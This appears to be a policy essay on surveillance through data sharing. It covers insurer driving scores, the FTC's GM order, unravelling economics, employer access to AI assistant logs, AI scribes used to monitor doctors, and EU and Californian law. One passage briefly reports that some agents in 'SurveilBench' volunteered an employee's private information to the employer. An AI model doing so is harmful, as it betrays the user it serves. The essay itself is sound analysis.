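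Progressive, one of the largest US car insurers, runs a programme called Snapshot that scores drivers on behaviour such as hard braking, phone use and late-night driving. The company says most participants save money, but roughly two in ten pay more. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) reports that over 21 million Americans share driving data with insurers in return for discounts of up to 40%.

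Insurers that track driving can also charge people more for risks that don't come from carelessness. A nurse who drives home at two in the morning may be more likely to crash, but can't avoid that risk by driving better. Insurance exists partly to share the cost of risks people didn't choose, and the more precisely an insurer prices each person, the less of that cost is shared. The argument that careful drivers should pay less is convincing when insurers charge more for phone use at the wheel, but much less so when they charge more for the hours someone works.

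### General Motors and the data its cars sent

Snapshot users at least know that they are sharing data with an insurer. Kenn Dahl, a Seattle-area driver who considered himself careful, didn't find out until after his premium rose by 21%. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2024 that a data broker had compiled a record of 640 trips in his leased Chevrolet over six months, including any speeding and hard braking. General Motors, the car's manufacturer, had supplied the data.

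In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM had used a misleading enrolment process to sign drivers up for its OnStar service and Smart Driver feature. It also alleged that GM collected precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles and sold this data without drivers' consent. GM settled, and the agency finalised its order on 14 January 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*.

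For 20 years, GM must get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from their cars, with some exceptions, such as sending a car's location to emergency services. It must also let drivers see and delete their data and, where the car allows it, turn off precise location tracking. For the first five years, GM may not share driving data or locations at all with consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for insurers and lenders.

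Consent is an easy question in this case, because the FTC alleged that drivers never gave it. The five-year ban is the most interesting part of the order because it applies even to drivers who would agree. If the order had required only consent, GM could have offered a year of free OnStar to anyone who ticked a box, then resumed sharing their data. It may be able to do that when the ban ends.

### How a free choice disappears

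When one driver accepts a discount, refusing can also become more expensive for everyone else. Economists call this unravelling, and AI Frontiers traces the idea to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separately in 1981. Suppose five drivers cost an insurer $400, $600, $800, $1,000 and $1,200 a year in claims. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $800, and breaks even. It then offers any driver who shares their driving data a price equal to the cost of their own claims.

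| Drivers who have shared their data | What each of the others pays |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| The $400 driver | $900 |
| The $400 and $600 drivers | $1,000 |
| The $400, $600 and $800 drivers | $1,100 |
| Everyone except the $1,200 driver | $1,200 |

The $400 driver shares first and saves $400. The remaining drivers cost more to insure on average, so their price rises to $900, which gives the $600 driver more reason to share. The $800 driver had nothing to gain at the start, but by the third round sharing would save $200. In the end only the worst driver hasn't shared, and the insurer can infer from this that the driver is the worst.

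In practice some people value their privacy enough to stop the process early. If each driver would pay $150 a year to keep their data private, the first three still share. The $1,000 driver would save only $100 by sharing and stays silent, along with the $1,200 driver, so both pay $1,100. Compared with the start, and counting lost privacy as a cost, the drivers have gained or lost as follows:

| Driver's yearly cost | Change in premium | Privacy lost | Overall |
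|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 less | $150 | $250 better off |
| $600 | $200 less | $150 | $50 better off |
| $800 | None | $150 | $150 worse off |
| $1,000 | $300 more | None | $300 worse off |
| $1,200 | $300 more | None | $300 worse off |

The insurer collects $4,000 before and after, so the five drivers together have lost $450 worth of privacy. They would be better off as a group only if the tracking prevented more than $450 of claims, or about 11%. The $800 driver pays the same as before and agreed to tracking only because two other people did, so that driver's consent, though real, is a poor reason to think the arrangement is good for them.

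An AI Frontiers essay predicts that AI assistants will spread this pattern well beyond driving. An assistant that has read someone's messages for years could easily vouch for their reliability to a landlord or employer, and people who declined to share such a reference would start to look suspicious. The essay argues that privacy laws can't prevent this because they can't stop people from disclosing information about themselves. But a law can bar the recipient from using that information. Since 2008, US law has barred health insurers from using genetic test results to set premiums, so a healthy person can't get a lower premium by volunteering a good result. The law doesn't cover life insurance, where the pressure to disclose remains.

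### Assistants that work for the employer

Employees usually have less choice than drivers, because changing jobs is harder than changing insurers. In guidelines from 2020, European data protection regulators considered it unlikely that employees could freely consent to an employer's use of their data, so employers there normally need another justification.

A work assistant is useful largely because it can see so much. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes OpenAI's agent using "connectors" to search a person's email, calendar and stored files. The article is mainly about what AI companies might do with this data, but employers can often see it too. Microsoft, for example, lets an organisation's administrators search staff's conversations with its Copilot assistant. An employer could therefore read an employee's request for help wording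 a resignation letter before the employee has decided to leave. The agent doesn't need to volunteer this information, as some agents did in SurveilBench, because the conversation is already recorded.

Employers have serious reasons to keep such records. Someone may paste a password or a customer's medical file into the wrong tool, and the company can't repair the damage without knowing what happened. It may also have to investigate harassment. American regulators have fined financial firms well over a billion dollars because staff discussed business in messaging apps that the firms didn't record. A sensor that detects a lorry driver falling asleep can also save the lives of the driver and other people on the road.

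These reasons support looking for particular dangers, but not reading everything in case something interesting turns up. The sensor in the lorry should wake the driver first. The employer needs to know that the driver was too tired to continue, but not what they were talking about on the phone. A security team can likewise search for leaked passwords without summarising anyone's career plans.

### The note-taker in the consulting room

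Doctors can now be the ones affected by dual loyalty. Many use an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (Cohen, Ajunwa and Parikh, 2025) warns that a hospital could use the same recordings to see how often a doctor departs from its guidelines, and to identify "efficiency outliers", who spend longer talking to patients than their employer would like. Employers have already ended the contracts of doctors who missed targets for the length of visits, though Cohen and colleagues don't say that scribes supplied the evidence. The software might also score doctors on how closely they follow a script, and a hospital could tie their pay to the score.

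Doctors' messages to patients could be used in a similar way. The Berkman Klein Center's *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (2025), a notice about the same article, mentions software that could track a doctor's responsiveness, tone and diagnostic reasoning.

Doctors accept AI scribes because they dislike paperwork. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual routine. With one scribe, Nabla, the average time spent writing a note fell from four and a half minutes to three minutes and 49 seconds, according to Medical Economics (2026). Relative to the comparison group, the saving was about 10%, which is about 27 seconds a note, or nine minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. The other scribe's effect on time was not statistically significant, but both modestly reduced burnout.

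Nine minutes is worth having, but it isn't much in exchange for giving an employer a searchable recording of every conversation. The hospital could provide the scribe without demanding that exchange, by deleting the audio once the doctor has approved the note and keeping the scribe's data away from the managers who set pay. A hospital that wants to check the quality of care can review a sample of notes, as hospitals did before scribes existed. Patients have an interest in this too, since doctors may cut a conversation short if they know its length will count against them.

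### What the law restricts

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* attributes the ban largely to the imbalance of power in those settings. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that infers from an employee's emails that they are unhappy. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, so the ban doesn't rule out the sensor in the lorry. The Act makes an exception for medical and safety purposes, but not for general monitoring of stress or burnout.

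The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the wider rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in employment. The rules were due in August 2026. They will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, as National Law Review confirms, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The delay also covers the Act's requirement that employers tell staff before using a high-risk system on them. Systems in use by the new date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so employers have some reason to install them early.

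In the United States, most of the law comes from the states. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that for employers' electronic monitoring there are "literally no rules of the road". California signed several on 30 September 2026, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises:

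| California law | What it does |
|---|---|
| AB 1883 | Restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system |
| AB 1331 | Generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms |
| SB 947 | Bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone solely on the basis of an automated system |
| SB 951 | Makes employers disclose when AI is a main cause of a mass layoff |

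When an employer relies mainly on an automated system, SB 947 also requires a person to check the decision against other information. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* reports that another new law protects doctors' right to use their own judgement when AI tools are involved in a patient's care. That should help doctors who disagree with the software, but it may not stop a hospital from tracking how often they disagree.

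Employers objected to AB 1883 in particular. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the bill severely restrained tools for safety, productivity and controlling access to worksites. That seems exaggerated, since HR Dive notes that the bill doesn't ban workplace surveillance in general and allows it for safety.

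Other states mostly require notice. Maine has joined Connecticut, Delaware and New York in requiring employers to tell staff about surveillance, according to Manatt's *State Law Updates in California, Maine and New York*. Maine also lets employees refuse to install tracking apps on their own phones, which is more useful than notice. In 2026, Colorado and Connecticut passed laws requiring employers to tell job applicants when they use automated hiring tools, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year*.

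Most of these rules would do little for the employee with the job offer. An agent that finds the letter is reading text, so the European ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply. A Californian manager who reads the agent's summary and quietly promotes someone else hasn't disciplined or dismissed anyone. New York requires the employer to give notice of its monitoring, but the employee probably acknowledged that notice on their first day. They would have a better claim under Europe's general data protection law, because the employer would have to explain why it needed to know about the letter.
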